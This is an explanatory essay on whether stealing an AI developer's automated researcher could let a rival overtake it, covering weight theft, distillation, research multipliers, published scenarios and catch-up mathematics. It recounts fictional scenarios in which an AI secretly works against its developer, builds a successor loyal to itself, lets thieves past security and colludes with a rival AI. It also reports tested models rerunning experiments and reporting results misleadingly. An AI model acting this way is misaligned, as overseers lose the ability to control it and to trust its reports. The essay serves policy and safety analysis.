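# Could a thief overtake an AI developer by stealing its automated researchers?

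## What would be stolen, and what overtaking means

AI companies increasingly use AI models to do the research behind their next models. An automated AI researcher is a model that does most of that work, from proposing and coding experiments to running them and judging the results. Like any trained model, it is stored as a file that someone could copy. A rival with a copy would have the same research tool as the company that built it. AI forecasters disagree about whether that rival could then pull ahead or would only catch up.

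*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a detailed fictional forecast, describes an invented American company, OpenBrain, whose model Agent-1 makes the company's algorithms improve 50 percent faster than they would without AI. DeepCent, the leading Chinese company in the story, is about six months behind. The forecasters estimate that stealing Agent-1 would speed up China's research by nearly 50 percent. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had warned of this kind of theft in 2024. DeepCent would be the thief, meaning the party that obtains the model without permission, and OpenBrain the victim, meaning the developer that made it. But OpenBrain still has Agent-1 after a theft, and goes on to build Agent-2, so DeepCent can overtake it only if something besides the theft makes DeepCent the faster of the two.

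### The file and the know-how

A modern AI model is a neural network, a mathematical function containing very many adjustable numbers called weights. During training, the developer feeds the network text and practice problems and adjusts the weights to improve its outputs. Inference is running the trained network, whether to answer customers or to do the developer's own research.

A thief who steals a model's weights avoids the cost of training it and pays only to run it. RAND (2024), an American research organisation that studied how to protect weights, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It put the cost of running such a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). Besides chips, the thief would need the model's architecture, meaning the network's design, but RAND thought an outsider might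 infer that from the weights.

Although each word is cheap to generate, heavy use is expensive. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day by mid-August 2026, at the prices customers pay, and the heaviest tenth of users more than $7,000. A thief with too few chips might therefore be unable to run many copies of a stolen automated researcher.

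The file also lacks the developer's algorithmic secrets, the unpublished know-how about training and running models, such as which data to use, which methods work at scale, and which promising ideas failed. The weights are the product of that know-how but mostly do not reveal it. How much a skilled thief could work out from them affects how long the copy stays useful.

### Weights, secrets and outputs

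Copying the weights immediately gives a rival the finished model, including abilities the developer has never offered to customers, and lets the rival run it without the developer's monitoring. The copy contains nothing the developer learns after the theft.

A rival that steals only algorithmic secrets still has to train its own model, which takes months and requires chips and data. But the secrets can improve every model it trains until they become outdated.

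Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, and it needs no access to the weights. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. A rival that distils a competitor's model without permission gets training examples, worked chains of reasoning and a capable grader for its own model's attempts. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, concludes that the practice helps China's developers remain "an even faster follower". "Follower" seems the right word, because a rival can distil only from a model it can query, and a developer can keep its best research model in-house. Even for models sold to the public, the size of the benefit is uncertain. CNAS concedes that a clean measurement would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data,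 and that no outside analyst has the means to do this.

Distillation has an extensive public record. According to CNAS, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude by three Chinese firms. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that in September 2026 three US security agencies accused six China-based firms of extracting capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on an industrial scale. The agencies' accusation concerns the models' outputs, and they did not allege that anyone copied weights.

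The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of a model's weights as of December 2025, although AI companies had suffered other breaches. No confirmed case appears to have become public since. The nearest precedents are leaks. RAND counted one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. The lack of public cases is only weak evidence that no theft has happened, since a successful thief has no reason to announce it and a victim may not know or may prefer not to tell. Still, outsiders have not been able to observe a thief using a stolen automated researcher, so estimates of what would happen after a theft come from modelling and scenarios.

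### The research multiplier

Most of those estimates depend on the research multiplier, which is how many times faster algorithms improve with AI help than without it. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, a companion to *AI 2027*, define it as the number of weeks of work without AI that would yield the same algorithmic progress as one week with it. OpenBrain's multiplier with Agent-1 is 1.5, so it makes as much algorithmic progress in twelve months as it would have made in eighteen without AI.

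The multiplier applies only to algorithmic progress, meaning better ways of turning computing power into capability. AI also advances because developers buy more computing power, and *AI 2027* attributes roughly half of current progress to each. If computing power keeps growing at the same rate, a multiplier of 1.5 therefore raises the overall pace by about 25 percent.

The research multiplier is also much smaller than the speedup on a single task. Kokotajlo and Lifland imagine an AI coder so fast and so cheap to copy that the coding part of research goes about 100 times faster, yet they estimate a research multiplier of only 5. Experiments still take time to run, and people still have to interpret the results and choose what to try next. For example, if a project takes four weeks of coding and one week of waiting for experiments, coding 100 times faster cuts the total from five weeks to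 about 1.04, a 4.8-fold speedup. Even instant coding would make the project only 5 times faster. For an AI that also matches the best human researchers at the rest of the job, again at far higher speed and in many copies, they estimate a multiplier of 25. They say these numbers rely heavily on intuition.

### How far AI research is automated in late 2026

No existing model is clearly an automated AI researcher yet, and the best ones are closer in some parts of research than in others. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has split the work into six categories and more than sixty tasks, rating each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. OpenAI sorted its own agents' work by the same scheme. The agents' output grew in every category between January and August 2026. Research and infrastructure code made up the largest share at the start, and high-level planning remained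 a minimal share.

The case for rapid automation rests mainly on trends. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter whose premise is that full automation is close. The Institute for Progress, or IFP, another American think tank, examined that premise in August and judged it uncertain but empirically supported. The length of software tasks that models can complete, measured by how long they take a person, has been doubling about every seven months. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, puts the recent doubling time at four months and treats seven as the older trend. A simple forecast by METR, which measures these task lengths, has AI performing over 99 percent of AI research tasks by 2032. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have suggested 2028.

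Evidence from inside the companies supports this. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. Anthropic also regularly tests how much a model can speed up a small training program. Its best result rose from about 3 times the starting speed in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By then its agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every eight-hour day worked by a human. The company aims to have a full automated researcher by March 2028.

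Inventing new methods has proved harder for AI models. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a test by Epoch AI of whether a model can carry a research project from idea to result. The testers picked a technique that people had recently discovered, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes, and two models trained before that discovery, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5. They asked each model to devise a new training method that would beat a strong baseline, with 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Sol's achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15 percent after the testers allowed for how much it slowed training. Sol seems to have produced it by copying older techniques.

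Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, then reported the results misleadingly. A laboratory run on such models would need a person to check every finding. Newer models that had evidently seen the human paper in training did better but still fell short of its results, which suggests that carrying out ideas is a bottleneck as well as having them. A single test built around one discovery cannot settle much, and Owen and Bye call recent progress "exceptionally fast".

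These findings are compatible because models excel when someone else has set the goal and a score shows whether they have met it, but are weaker at deciding what is worth doing. Anthropic reports that a large gap remains in that kind of judgement. At OpenAI, people still set the priorities, and they intervened at least once in over half of the agents' successes on tasks that would take a human four to eight hours.

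The effect of all this on the research multiplier is less clear. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about 4 times as much with AI as without. Anthropic suspects the true figure was somewhat lower, and output per person doesn't measure the pace of algorithmic progress, for the same reason that coding speed doesn't measure research speed. The wider measurements that IFP reviewed in August conflicted. Anthropic's benchmarking showed its latest models on a steeper trend, while Epoch AI's showed no recent speedup. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, also from August, adds that limits on computing power, or the need for data from real-world experiments, could hold back progress even after agents acquire better judgement.

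A thief who copied the best model's weights today would get a model that is very strong at engineering and runs experiments quickly, but the thief would still need good researchers of its own to direct it. Most arguments about overtaking assume the harder case, a model that needs little direction.

### Parity, overtaking and the finish line

A thief reaches parity when its models are as capable as the victim's best, and overtakes the victim when its models are better. A thief could reach parity without ever overtaking, but parity alone would be a serious loss for the victim. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, theft of weights could erase "potentially years of technological advantage" and make the race between developers worse.

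Suppose the thief starts twelve months behind, measured in months of progress at the victim's normal speed. The theft closes ten months of that gap, but not the last two, because the victim has kept working since it finished the stolen model. If the two then advance at equal speed, the thief stays two months behind and never overtakes the victim.

To overtake the victim, the thief must be faster after the theft and have enough time to catch up. A thief that starts two months behind and moves at 1.2 times the victim's speed gains a fifth of a month every month, so it draws level after ten months. Whether that is soon enough depends on the finish line, meaning the capability level that decides the race, and there is no agreement on where that is. It could be artificial superintelligence, which Kokotajlo and Lifland define as AI vastly better than the best human at every cognitive task. A government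 might care more about a lower level, such as a commanding advantage in cyber operations. If the victim is six months from the finish line at the time of the theft, it crosses while the thief is still more than three weeks behind. If it is eighteen months away, the thief gets there first by nearly six weeks.

A thief can also take the lead and then lose it. Suppose a thief is two months behind, has fewer chips, and works at only four-fifths of the victim's speed. If the victim halts for three months to fix a safety problem, the thief passes it halfway through the third month and stays ahead until two months after the victim resumes. If the finish line was a year of the victim's work away when the halt began, the victim still reaches it first, by about two and a half months. The thief would reach it first only if it was less than two months of the victim's work away at that point.

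## Published scenarios of theft and pursuit

In 2024, Aschenbrenner was most worried about a theft just before an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems do the research that produces their successors, and the successors do it even faster. A country that copied the automated researcher at that point could start its own intelligence explosion and eliminate the American lead, even if it had been far behind. He thought that stealing a model like GPT-4 would do China little good, because China would still not know how to build the next one.

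If the United States lost its lead, China would only be level with it. China would need a further advantage to pull ahead, and Aschenbrenner suggests two in reply to people who expect the United States to stay just ahead however much leaks. China may be able to build more, since he thinks a 100-gigawatt computing cluster would be much easier to build there than in America. It may also be less cautious. He argues that if the two sides have equally good models, these advantages might be enough for China to reach superintelligence first. He doesn't estimate how much faster either advantage would make China, so he identifies a way for it to overtake the United States without showing that this is likely.

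Aschenbrenner's other reply works even if China never gets ahead. A developer can stop to deal with a safety problem if its lead is a year or two, but not if it is only a month or two. The United States could therefore win the race and still have run enormous risks. He also saw that poor security could make a developer lose its lead before any theft. Protection against a determined state takes years to build. A company that reached the brink of superintelligence without it would have to either press on and expect to be robbed, or wait for the security work to finish while its rivals caught up.

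### The theft of Agent-2

*AI 2027* presents a similar fear as a month-by-month story, with figures for both sides. By mid-2026 in the story, China has about 12 percent of the world's computing power for AI, and the chips it makes itself are about three years behind the best. The government begins to merge the country's AI research around DeepCent. Chinese intelligence thinks it can steal OpenBrain's weights, but perhaps only once, because OpenBrain will notice and tighten its security. China's leaders can steal Agent-1 now or wait for a better model that may be too well guarded.

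The thieves wait for Agent-2, which appears in January 2027 and triples the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress. In February they use an insider's credentials to copy it from about 25 servers in less than two hours, taking roughly 4 percent of the file from each. OpenBrain's monitoring detects the transfer too late. The President orders retaliatory cyberattacks on DeepCent, but they do little damage because the Chinese have cut their main data centre off from outside networks. DeepCent then spends about a month getting Agent-2 to run well on its mixture of chips, with Agent-2 doing much of the engineering.

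By that time OpenBrain has Agent-3, which raises its research multiplier to 4. Further improvements raise it to 10 in June and 25 in August. DeepCent, which has kept training the stolen model, reaches 10 in August, so the forecasters put it two months behind OpenBrain.

The theft has helped DeepCent cut OpenBrain's lead from six months in mid-2026 to two months, but DeepCent is now falling further behind. The forecasters estimate that it moves at half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has 10 percent of the world's computing power for AI and OpenBrain has 20 percent. Two months is also a large lead, because at a multiplier of 25, OpenBrain makes as much algorithmic progress in that time as it would have made in about four years without AI.

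In the forecasters' account, automation makes a shortage of chips harder to overcome. Brilliant human researchers could once make up for weaker hardware, as the forecasters say happened at the Chinese company DeepSeek. When AI systems do all the research on both sides, a thief has a similar system running on half as many chips and can no longer count on better people to make up the difference.

DeepCent's position also depends on the theft happening only once. A spy passes on the design of Agent-3 and the plans for Agent-4 before American investigators catch him, but DeepCent never gets the weights of either. Agent-3 is a file of about 10 terabytes, and OpenBrain closes so many of its fast outside connections that copying the file by the same method would take more than three months. If the best models became smaller, or if a thief could take only the parts that later training had changed,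 DeepCent might refresh its stolen copy every few months. DeepCent would then stay closer to OpenBrain but would still need some other advantage to overtake it.

### Two endings and a variant

The story splits into two endings in October 2027. By then OpenBrain has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human, and the company's safety staff have found signs that the model is working against the company. A committee of executives and officials votes on whether to keep using it, and each ending follows one result of the vote.

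In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. DeepCent falls from two months behind to three by November, and OpenBrain has superintelligence by the end of the year, so the thief never overtakes its victim. OpenBrain's lead doesn't keep people safe, however, because Agent-4 has designed its successor to serve Agent-4. The successor later makes a deal with China's AI, which is also disloyal to its makers, and the system they build together kills nearly everyone in 2030.

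In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and spends October training Safer-1, a weaker model whose reasoning people can read. Safer-1 gives a multiplier of 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4. By December the American and Chinese models are about equally capable. OpenBrain doesn't regain Agent-4's October level until January, a delay of roughly three months, which is longer than its two-month lead. DeepCent still doesn't pull clearly ahead, presumably because it was the slower of the two to begin with.

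OpenBrain then regains the lead through its computing power. In November the President uses the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to close the AI projects of five trailing American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world total from 20 percent to 50 percent, five times DeepCent's share. American cyberattacks, and DeepCent's precautions against them, slow the Chinese project by about 25 percent in December and 40 percent in February. By February 2028 OpenBrain has a multiplier of 200 to DeepCent's 150.

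The American recovery depends on the political assumption that the other companies' leaders would accept the President's order, which they do in return for a say in the merged project. The order removes the only advantage the forecasters had given China in August, that nearly all its chips were devoted to one project. The forecasters concede that if the chief executives resisted, the result would be "a huge political and legal nightmare". If OpenBrain had paused and then failed to get the other companies' chips, it would have had only twice DeepCent's computing power, and the contest would have been closer.

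DeepCent's haste also harms China in a way that the multipliers don't measure. Its leaders suspect that their model has the same fault as Agent-4, but they can't slow down without falling behind, so they settle for a quick fix that seems good enough. The fix fails, and in July 2028 the model's successor secretly offers to betray China in negotiations with the American AI. A thief that had overtaken OpenBrain with such a model would have had the better AI but no control over it.

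The forecasters have moved their dates since publication. According to notes they added to *AI 2027*, they had thought 2027 the most likely year, but their medians, the dates by which they gave even odds, were somewhat later. Lifland's median for an AI that outperforms the best human coders was 2030. A July 2025 update moved the forecast's median for that milestone a year and a half later but kept 2027 as a serious possibility. A delay alone doesn't help the thief or the victim, since the pursuit depends on their relative speeds, but it would matter if one side used the extra years to build far more chips.

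The thief gets ahead in *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later variant of the original story by the same group, AI Futures Project. The group keeps the 2027 setting because it thinks much the same would happen in 2030 or 2035, but gives OpenBrain two strong American competitors only a month behind it. China steals Agent-2 as before, then steals Agent-4 in October. This time nobody at OpenBrain notices, because Agent-4 does much of the company's security work and lets the thieves in.

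A few weeks later the American government concludes that Agent-4 is probably misaligned, meaning it pursues aims its developers did not intend, and orders OpenBrain to turn it off. DeepCent has meanwhile used its copy to bring its own model almost up to Agent-4's level. DeepCent then freezes the copies of Agent-4 too, but keeps the improved model. At the start of November the United States is behind China for the first time. The President transfers most of OpenBrain's computing power to Elaris Labs, one of the two competitors, and by early December the Americans narrowly regain the lead.

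China leads for about a month, and only because it secretly stole America's best model, Agent-4, and America then shut that model down. If America had kept running Agent-4 after the theft, both sides would have had the same model, and America would have had more chips to run it on. A shutdown without the theft would probably have led to something like the tie in the slowdown ending. The secrecy of the theft also mattered. If American officials had known that China had Agent-4, they would have known that shutting it down could put them behind, and they might have bargained with China first or left a dangerous model running.

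Kokotajlo found the variant's run of crises and treaties "a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic", but he took it seriously because similar things happen quite often in the group's tabletop exercises, in which people play the governments and companies involved. The exercises are some evidence of how people might behave under pressure, but much weaker evidence of how fast DeepCent's research would go, because the organisers have to choose that speed themselves.

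### When neither side knows the other's speed

A hypothetical case from an online discussion of AI safety involves two parties, X and Y, which could be companies or countries. X has a model that automates about 90 percent of AI research. On X's chips, that model can produce a much better one in four months, and the better one can produce something close to superintelligence in another four. Y has obtained the first model, perhaps by theft, but has only a fifth of X's computing power. If speed is proportional to computing power, each step takes Y 20 months. X would then finish after 8 months and Y after 40, so X could stop work for 32 months and still finish at the same time as Y.

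Y becomes a threat because neither side knows these figures. Each side estimates how long a single step will take, with a range that it thinks has an 80 percent chance of containing the true value. Each knows more about its own project than about the other's.

| | Months per step for X | Months per step for Y |
|---|---|---|
| X's estimate | 2 to 8 | 5 to 80 |
| Y's estimate | 1 to 16 | 10 to 40 |

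In the original argument, X therefore fears that Y could have superintelligence in as little as 5 months, and both sides think Y could well win. But 5 months covers only one of two steps. If both steps are equally fast or equally slow, the ends of the ranges double, so X expects to need between 4 and 16 months and thinks Y will need between 10 and 160. The ranges still overlap slightly, so X can't rule out losing, but Y wins only if X is unusually slow and Y is unusually fast.

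By a rough calculation, Y has about a 9 percent chance of finishing first, whichever side's estimates one uses. This assumes that each side's time follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, fitted to the ranges in the table, and that X's time is independent of Y's. The chance is lower if a quick first step doesn't make a quick second step more likely.

Even 9 percent is probably too high, because X and Y start from the same model and face the same research problems, so their luck would be correlated. If the next step proves hard, it will be hard for both, and Y will still take about five times as long as X. Uncertainty about how hard the problems are therefore gives Y very little chance of winning. Y's chance comes from things that could differ between the two, such as hidden chips, an idea that only one side has, or a decision by X to slow down.

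Fear could still make both sides race. In the hypothetical case, the leaders on each side regard losing as only somewhat better than human extinction, so even a small chance of losing is hard to ignore. Neither side can verify the other's promise to spend half its computing power on safety. X might therefore cut its safety work to guard against a rival that the central estimate puts almost three years behind.

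Without the theft, Y would have needed another 12 to 24 months to build a comparable model. Even on the most pessimistic figures, X would have had a year longer to test its systems and negotiate with Y, whether or not one corrects the arithmetic for the second step. The importance of that year depends on how much computing power the remaining steps need. A thief with the model but few chips is a distant threat if those steps need a great deal of computing power, but much more dangerous if a clever algorithm would be enough.

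### Catching up through chips and access

Anthropic's *2028*, an essay published in May 2026, is about a pursuit in which nobody steals weights. It describes Chinese developers keeping up by smuggling American chips, renting data centres abroad and distilling American models. They also use those models in their research. This last method is the closest to stealing an automated researcher, because it gives the Chinese company the model's labour. But the company has no copy of the weights, so the American developer can cut off its access.

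The essay describes two scenarios for 2028. In the first, Washington has tightened its export controls and made distillation harder, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. In the second, it has left the gaps open or loosened the controls. The introduction warns that China could end up "even overtaking America", but in the second scenario Chinese models are still a few months behind and "slightly less capable". China benefits by using them faster in its economy and armed forces, and by selling cheap AI abroad.

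So China may come out ahead in using AI while its models remain behind. That could matter more militarily than a benchmark score, but it isn't overtaking. The second scenario is also close to the present situation. Anthropic put the American lead at several months or more when it published the essay, so a lead of a few months in 2028 would mean the gap had narrowed somewhat or stayed about the same.

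Much of the essay's reasoning weighs against a Chinese lead. It cites an analysis of company plans in which Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, produces 4 percent as much total processing performance as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. More computing power allows more experiments, which lead to better algorithms, and Anthropic expects this advantage to compound as models take over the research. On that view, a follower with few chips falls further behind as research becomes more automated, even if it has good models. China needs American chips to avoid this, so the outcome of both scenarios depends on what they assume the US government will let it buy or rent.

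Anthropic would gain from the policies it recommends. It competes with the Chinese developers it accuses of distillation, and one of its three proposals is that the government should promote American AI abroad. Other sources support parts of its case. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China, and executives at leading Chinese AI companies complain of a chip shortage. But the essay gives no calculation to show that the proposed policies would produce a lead of 12 to 24 months, or that inaction would produce one of a few months, so those figures are best read as the company's judgement, offered in support of its proposals.

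In the essay, Anthropic also regards the competition as a lasting contest that neither side wins permanently. If so, a thief that progresses even slightly faster than its victim will eventually overtake it, while a brief lead, such as a slower thief might take during a pause, would matter less. A brief lead is far more valuable in the scenarios where superintelligence decides the outcome permanently, provided that the lead comes at the right moment.

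### What the chosen numbers decide

Only two of these accounts give speeds for both sides, and in both the thief is slower. DeepCent moves at half of OpenBrain's pace in August 2027, and Y moves at a fifth of X's. Neither thief would overtake the developer at those speeds. DeepCent catches up only after OpenBrain gives up its best model, and it takes the lead only in the variant where it has also stolen that model. Y wins only if the central estimates are badly wrong. Aschenbrenner's thief is faster because he assumes that China can build more or will take fewer precautions, but he doesn't say how large either advantage would be.

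The writers chose these speeds, so the scenarios aren't evidence of how likely a thief is to be faster. The forecasters thought that AI progress during 2027 could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster than they depicted. The variant's author let the final treaty hold partly because a treaty was easier to model than a war. Scenarios are more useful for showing which assumptions an outcome depends on. Raising OpenBrain's share of the world's chips from 20 percent to 50 percent was enough to restore its lead in one ending, and a second theft followed by a shutdown was enough to reverse it in the variant. Whether a real thief could have the larger share, or a real victim would stop, depends on facts about chips, customers and governments that scenario writers have to assume.

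## The argument that a shared tool speeds up both sides equally

According to the argument from symmetric acceleration, a thief could not overtake the victim by stealing its automated researcher, because the victim still has the model. A copy is no better than the original, so the theft brings the thief at most to parity. The stolen model might make the thief's research ten times faster, but it has already done the same for the victim. The victim still has more of the other things research needs, chiefly computing power, so the thief progresses more slowly and falls behind again after nearly drawing level.

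Two laboratories with the same model can still differ greatly in output. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) compares computing power to factory equipment: a company with few production lines can still make a flagship product, but can't make much of it. *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, in the newsletter ChinaTalk, complains that people who worry about China matching American models overlook America's advantage in computing power, which it discusses under the heading "10x More AI Workers". If the product is an automated researcher, the side with more chips can run more researchers and give them more computing power for their experiments.

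AI Futures Project used this reasoning in *Why America Wins*, a reply to readers who thought *AI 2027* underrated China. The group wrote that China's thefts never close the gap because "it all comes down to compute". Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, reached a similar view in *DeepSeek's success isn't much of an update on a smaller US-China gap*. He expects China to steal the key early American models, including ones that can fully replace human experts, and thinks the United States would do the same if China led. The two countries would then differ mainly in their computing power, how long they take to adapt a stolen model, and how well they use it. "Of these, compute seems most important", he writes, partly because the AI can help with the other two.

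Others who discuss copying also expect it to narrow the gap but not to put the copier ahead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese strategy in which smuggled chips and stolen technology keep China one or two years behind instead of four or five. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that copying a leader's methods probably could not make up for a tenfold difference in computing power. Even a company that understood a new method at once would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, while the leader kept advancing. A thief with the weights skips that training run and so ends up closer to the leader, but it has to train the next model itself.

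The economist Parker Whitfill gives an example that seems to contradict this argument. Suppose OpenAI uses GPT-6 to train GPT-7, and GPT-7 to train GPT-8. A fast follower that gets hold of GPT-8 could use it to train GPT-9 and take the lead after spending far less on research. But OpenAI has GPT-8 too, and has probably already started on GPT-9. The follower has saved the cost of developing two models, which puts it ahead only if it can spend the savings on something that makes it faster, such as more chips. The example works better against the claim Whitfill was questioning, that automated research will make the leader's advantage permanent.

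### How much faster the thief must be

Three quantities decide the outcome if both sides move at constant speeds. The relative research speed, r, is the thief's speed divided by the victim's. The gap, G, is how far behind the thief is once it has the stolen model running, measured in months of progress at the victim's normal speed. The distance, D, is the number of months the victim needs to reach the finish line at that speed.

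Each month the victim makes one month of progress and the thief makes r months, so the gap shrinks by r − 1. If r is greater than 1, the thief draws level after

G / (r − 1) months.

If r is 1 or less, it never does. Drawing level is also useless if the victim has already finished. The victim finishes after D months, while the thief has D + G months of progress to make and needs (D + G) / r months to make it. The thief therefore finishes first only if

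r > 1 + G/D.

Suppose the thief is two months behind and the victim is eight months from finishing. To finish first, the thief has to be more than 1.25 times as fast as the victim. At 1.2 times the victim's speed, as in the earlier example, it would catch up two months after the victim had finished. At 1.5 times, it would catch up after four months and finish about six weeks ahead.

The table gives the speed that the thief has to exceed for other gaps and distances.

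| Gap after the theft | Victim 3 months from the finish | Victim 8 months away | Victim 24 months away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.33 | 1.13 | 1.04 |
| 2 months | 1.67 | 1.25 | 1.08 |
| 6 months | 3.00 | 1.75 | 1.25 |

The less time a thief has to overtake the developer, the larger the advantage it needs, from slight in a long race to very large near the finish. This complicates Aschenbrenner's fear of a theft just before an intelligence explosion, when the thief would have the least time left.

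The formulas need one correction, since a follower may be fast only because it is behind. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower that advances both through its own research and by picking up the leader's discoveries. The second source closes a fixed share of the gap each month, so it provides a lot of progress while the gap is wide and none once the two are level. Gan proves that such a follower never passes a leader that moves at least as fast as the follower would through its own research alone. If the leader is slower than that, the follower eventually passes it, unless the leader reaches the finish line first.

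The r in the formulas should therefore leave out borrowed progress. In Gan's main example, the follower at first gets 81 percent of its progress from the leader's discoveries. At equal capability, its own research would run at only 13 percent of the leader's pace. These numbers are hypothetical, but they show that a follower can catch up quickly and still be far too slow to overtake.

Gan's model also formalizes symmetric acceleration. Better AI models make research more productive, but when the two sides are level, their models are equally good, so this productivity "multiplies both sides equally and drops out". The leader then stays ahead if its remaining resources let it move at least as fast as the follower.

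### Splitting the thief's speed into chips and skill

Greenblatt's list suggests a way to break r into parts:

r = (thief's research compute / victim's research compute)^a × (how well the thief uses the model / how well the victim does).

Research compute is the computing power left, after serving customers, for experiments, training and running AI researchers. The exponent a, which economists call an elasticity, measures how strongly the pace of research depends on research compute. Doubling the pace takes twice as much research compute if a is 1, and four times as much if a is 0.5.

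The published scenarios mostly assume that the exponent a is about 1. In *AI 2027*, DeepCent has half of OpenBrain's computing power and moves at half its pace. Similarly, Y has a fifth of X's computing power and moves at a fifth of its pace. DeepCent's slowness is "mainly due to the compute deficit", not entirely, so the exponent implied by *AI 2027* may be a little below 1. Gan assumes an exponent of 0.5.

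If a thief has a fifth of the victim's research compute and equal skill, its relative speed r is 0.2 when the exponent a is 1, and 0.45 when a is 0.5. Diminishing returns more than double the thief's relative speed, but they can't make the thief faster than the victim, because a fraction below 1 raised to any positive power is still below 1. Even at a = 0.1, the thief would move at only 0.85 of the victim's speed. To match that speed, the thief would have to use the model five times as well as the victim does if a is 1, or 2.2 times as well if a is 0.5.

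Diminishing returns also hold back a thief that has more chips than its victim. In the example with a two-month gap and eight months to the finish, the thief needs r above 1.25. That takes over 25 percent more research compute than the victim has if a is 1, and over 56 percent more if a is 0.5. A low exponent therefore makes chips matter less for both sides, and skill, caution and organisation matter more.

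### Evidence on returns to research compute

Nobody has measured *a* for research that AI systems do by themselves. The available estimates differ, and they come from laboratories where people did most of the thinking.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) is the most direct attempt to measure whether computing power can substitute for researchers. It uses data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, when computing power became much cheaper relative to salaries. If the companies responded by shifting their spending towards chips, that would suggest chips can do some of the work of researchers. The elasticity of substitution measures how well one input can replace the other. Above 1, plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other, and at zero it can't at all.

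Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between computing power and researchers in two ways. When they counted raw computing power, they got 2.58, which suggests that the two are good substitutes. When they allowed for the fact that experiments near the frontier need far more computing power as the best models grow, they got −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. On this second estimate, additional researchers achieve nothing without more large experiments.

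The data can't settle which version is right. There are only 27 observations, the headcounts include staff who do no research, and research compute is a guess, fixed at a third of training compute for every company and year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026), which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote, calls the findings inconclusive.

The disagreement matters less, however, for a thief with an automated researcher. A laboratory that is short of chips can hire more people, but automated researchers need chips to run. If the thief has a fifth of the victim's computing power and divides it between experiments and AI researchers in the same way, it can run a fifth as many of each, so it has no surplus of one to make up for a shortage of the other. In both of Whitfill and Wu's versions, the thief's total research effort is then a fifth of the victim's, provided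 that the two sides work on models of the same size and human researchers no longer contribute much.

The amount of progress the extra effort produces remains uncertain. Five times as many researchers will make less than five times as much progress if they duplicate one another's work or have to wait for the same results. Whitfill and Wu include a penalty for this in their equations but don't estimate it. If there is no penalty, a is 1 in the fully automated case.

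Companies' budgets are further evidence of how much each input contributes to research effort. If a company spends efficiently, another dollar would do equally well on any input, and each input's share of spending equals its elasticity. Cunningham and colleagues use this rule, citing an earlier estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models, which leaves roughly two-thirds for chips and other costs. AI Futures Project puts OpenAI's spending on computing power at six times its spending on labour, which implies that computing power's share is 86 percent. That share probably rises with automation, because AI labour appears in the budget as computing power. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI coders had grown 100-fold in six months.

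One estimate seems to point strongly the other way, but only for research done by people. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) puts the elasticity of research output with respect to labour at 0.8, which means that 10% more researchers yield about 8% more research. If the exponents for labour and computing power add up to 1, the exponent for computing power is only 0.2. A rival with a fifth of the leader's chips but an equally large human staff would then work at 0.72 of the leader's speed, which favours countries with many researchers and few chips. Once AI systems supply the labour, the amount of labour also depends on computing power, so the exponent for computing power rises to 1.

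AI Futures Project has moved away from the simple proportion in its scenario. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), better coding automation matters less as a company runs short of computing power for experiments. An outside researcher's summary gives the model's default exponents as 0.65 for experiment compute and about 0.5 for coding labour. With those exponents, a thief with a fifth of the victim's experiment compute and coding labour would move at 0.35 to 0.45 times the victim's speed. DeepCent, with half of OpenBrain's chips and an equally good model, would move at 0.64 to 0.71 times OpenBrain's speed, noticeably faster than in *AI 2027*. The forecasters say that only some of the model's settings are based on data and the rest are intuitive guesses.

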